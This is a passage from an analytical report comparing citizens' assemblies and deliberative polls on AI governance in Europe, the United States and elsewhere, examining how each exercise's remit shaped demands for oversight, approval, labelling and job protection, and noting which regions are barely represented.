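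Neither agenda covered who pays for harm, whether a product needs approval before release, what happens to people whose work agents take over, or how fast companies should build more powerful systems. It would be unfair to expect a company to poll the world on whether it should need a licence, but Meta draws a large conclusion from a narrow agenda. On its page about the 2024 forum, Meta says the public in these regions broadly supports a vision for personalised AI, then goes on to "personal superintelligence", which was not in either of the forum's guiding questions.

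### The assemblies side by side

Assemblies deal more directly with legal questions, but no two had the same remit. The table compares what assemblies in five countries asked for.

| Demand | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland | Ireland (health only) | Australia (health only) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight body | Asked for, weakly | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for | Asked for (survey) |
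| Approval before release | Not discussed | Not discussed | Asked for, weakly | Asked for | Asked for (survey) |
| Labels or notices | Asked for, weakly | Asked for | — | — | Asked for (poll) |
| Human decision | Asked for | Asked for, weakly | — | — | Asked for, weakly (poll) |
| Liability | Asked for, weakly | Not discussed | — | — | Asked for, weakly |
| Job protection | Asked for | Asked for | — | Concern raised, no demand | — |
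| Pause | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |

"Weakly" marks demands that appear only as an idea to explore, in a preamble, as a principle without a rule, or in ambiguous wording. "Not discussed" means that the subject does not appear in the published text or the organisers' account, though members may have talked about it. A dash means that published summaries don't settle the matter. The American column draws on several exercises, and "survey" or "poll" means that researchers wrote the proposal and participants supported it. The label in the American column is a notice that a chatbot is a bot, which nearly all the American participants in Meta's 2023 forum wanted in some form.

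No cell in the table is marked "rejected", so every apparent disagreement is between a country that asked for something and one that did not mention it.

The row on approval is the most informative. The two health juries met on opposite sides of the world, under different health systems, and both wanted some form of permission before hospitals use AI. The panels in Belgium and Switzerland, which are much closer to Ireland, did not mention approval. The demand for approval follows subject much more closely than location, since approval is familiar from medicine and the Maryland researchers compared their test with drug tests.

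Belgium and Switzerland are the best pair to compare, because both panels had a broad subject and let members write what they liked. Both asked, at least weakly, for oversight, labels, human control and protection for workers. Their agreement gives some hope that European countries could share a policy, but one would also expect it from two groups who had followed the same news about deepfakes and lost jobs.

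### European industry and Swiss neutrality

The two texts differ most on economic power. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union reports that members wanted Europe to promote companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, as European champions instead of national ones. They suggested relaxing the rules on public investment in AI for European companies only, letting the EU buy stakes in firms, building a European search engine and social network, and ending tax competition between member states.

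The Swiss members asked for none of this. They wanted long-term public funding for research and a federal office that would respect five Swiss values, with neutrality listed first.

National circumstances explain part of the contrast. Belgium belongs to the EU and hosts NATO's headquarters, so its citizens could hardly appeal to neutrality, and they can imagine the EU, with its 450 million people, competing with the United States. Switzerland has nine million people, is outside the EU and has two of Europe's strongest technical universities, so public research is the obvious field for it to excel in.

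The Belgian panel's remit explains more of its focus on Europe. One of its questions was what European politicians and companies should focus on, which invited answers about European companies. The panel was also part of an EU presidency that wanted to strengthen the bloc's "competitiveness and strategic autonomy", and the organisers' list of the challenges AI poses began with the EU's technological independence. The members did choose their own sub-themes, including Europe's place in the world, but they did so after reading the question.

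The Swiss setting pushed the other way, because a university hosted the assembly and its main lecturer covered open models and Swiss initiatives.

People's initial attitudes, which organisers could not yet have influenced, do not clearly show whether Belgium and Switzerland differed. Belgian members began with an average of 4.9 out of 5 on the statement that AI could offer the country new economic opportunities. In the EPFL AI Center's survey, 28% of respondents were very or extremely enthusiastic about better Swiss competitiveness. The questions differ, since someone can think that AI might help the economy without feeling excited about it. The Belgian figure also comes from 60 people who had agreed to give up three weekends, while the Swiss one comes from everyone who filled in a questionnaire.

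The two texts are also more similar than their tone suggests. Both groups wanted more resources for universities and research centres, and the Belgian members admitted that Europe might not win a global competition for AI. The Swiss proposals mention neutrality only once, in brackets. The remit is therefore the better explanation for the Belgian interest in industry, though the mention of neutrality does reflect a national difference. Asking both groups the same question, such as whether public money for AI should go first to universities, companies or neither, would have allowed a better comparison than the two texts do.

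### New institutions and one American law

European panels asked for new bodies, including a Swiss federal office and an Irish regulator and commissioner. The American deliberative poll of October 2025 dealt with the details of Colorado's Act. This could look like the familiar contrast between Europeans who look to the state and Americans who prefer to leave it out.

The remit accounts for nearly all of this difference. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the organisers turned to Colorado's law because there was no federal legislation on AI, while most states had introduced bills. Participants rated the proposals in that law, so they could not have asked for a new agency, just as the Norwegians who discussed parole could not have asked for a basic income. When the Maryland researchers offered Americans a new federal agency, 74% supported it. In the Swiss survey, 70% wanted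 public authorities to set a strict framework for AI development. The questions differ, but the answers show no sign of American reluctance to regulate AI.

Americans and Indians differed in Meta's 2025 forum on AI glasses. After deliberating, 39% of the 319 American participants thought governments should decide how people can use the glasses in public, and 46% were opposed. For private settings, 15% were in favour. Participants doubted the government's motives and competence, and whether anyone could enforce such rules. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab found that Indian participants, who were asked the same question, slightly preferred government rules in public spaces.

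Yet the Americans did want some limits. Support for having no rules on glasses in public fell from 36% to 24% during the event, and 80% wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises, up from 63%. The question also concerned government rules for people wearing glasses, whereas the Maryland surveys concerned government requirements for companies that sell software to banks and hospitals. An American could easily want the government to test a bank's algorithm but not to regulate her glasses. Nobody has asked Europeans about the glasses, so it is unknown whether they would answer differently.

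National politics still matters because it shapes what organisers ask participants to consider. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, so American organisers naturally asked people about a state law. The Irish jurors already had the AI Act and asked for legislation to close its gaps. If Congress had passed a similar act in 2024, Stanford would probably have polled on that, and the American results might have been much closer to the European ones.

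### The regions barely represented

Most of the exercises took place in western Europe and the United States, and the rest of the world appears in them very unevenly:

- Latin America is present only through Brazil, in one poll about chatbots.
- Africa is present through Nigeria and South Africa, and the Middle East through Saudi Arabia and Turkey, all in Meta's 2024 forum.
- South Asia is present through India, in three polls about products.
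- East Asia hardly appears. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information, which treats AI mainly as a remedy.
- Eastern Europe took part through the EU's panel on democracy, where AI was one theme among many.
- China, Japan, Russia, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Pacific islands are missing from the comparison altogether.

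China's absence matters most for questions about the pace of development, because Chinese companies build some of the most capable systems and any agreement to slow down would affect Chinese citizens.

Even the countries that took part are only partly represented. The 2024 forum ran online in English, Hindi, Turkish and Arabic, but Hindi is the mother tongue of only about 44% of Indians, and many Nigerians are more comfortable in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo than in English. People without a reliable connection could not join, and they probably have the least experience of AI. Saudi participants can safely say that an AI agent should forget their shopping habits, but unlike participants in Spain, they would have reason to be careful if asked whether an independent body should oversee the government's use of AI.

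The subject also varies by region. In Europe, governments, universities and patients' groups have asked people open questions about how AI should fit into society. In Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, an American company has asked people how its products should behave. The apparent difference between Europeans who care about institutions and Nigerians who care about convenience is therefore largely a result of who asked the questions. Putting the Irish health jury's question to a health jury in Lagos would be an inexpensive way to start finding out whether their views differ.
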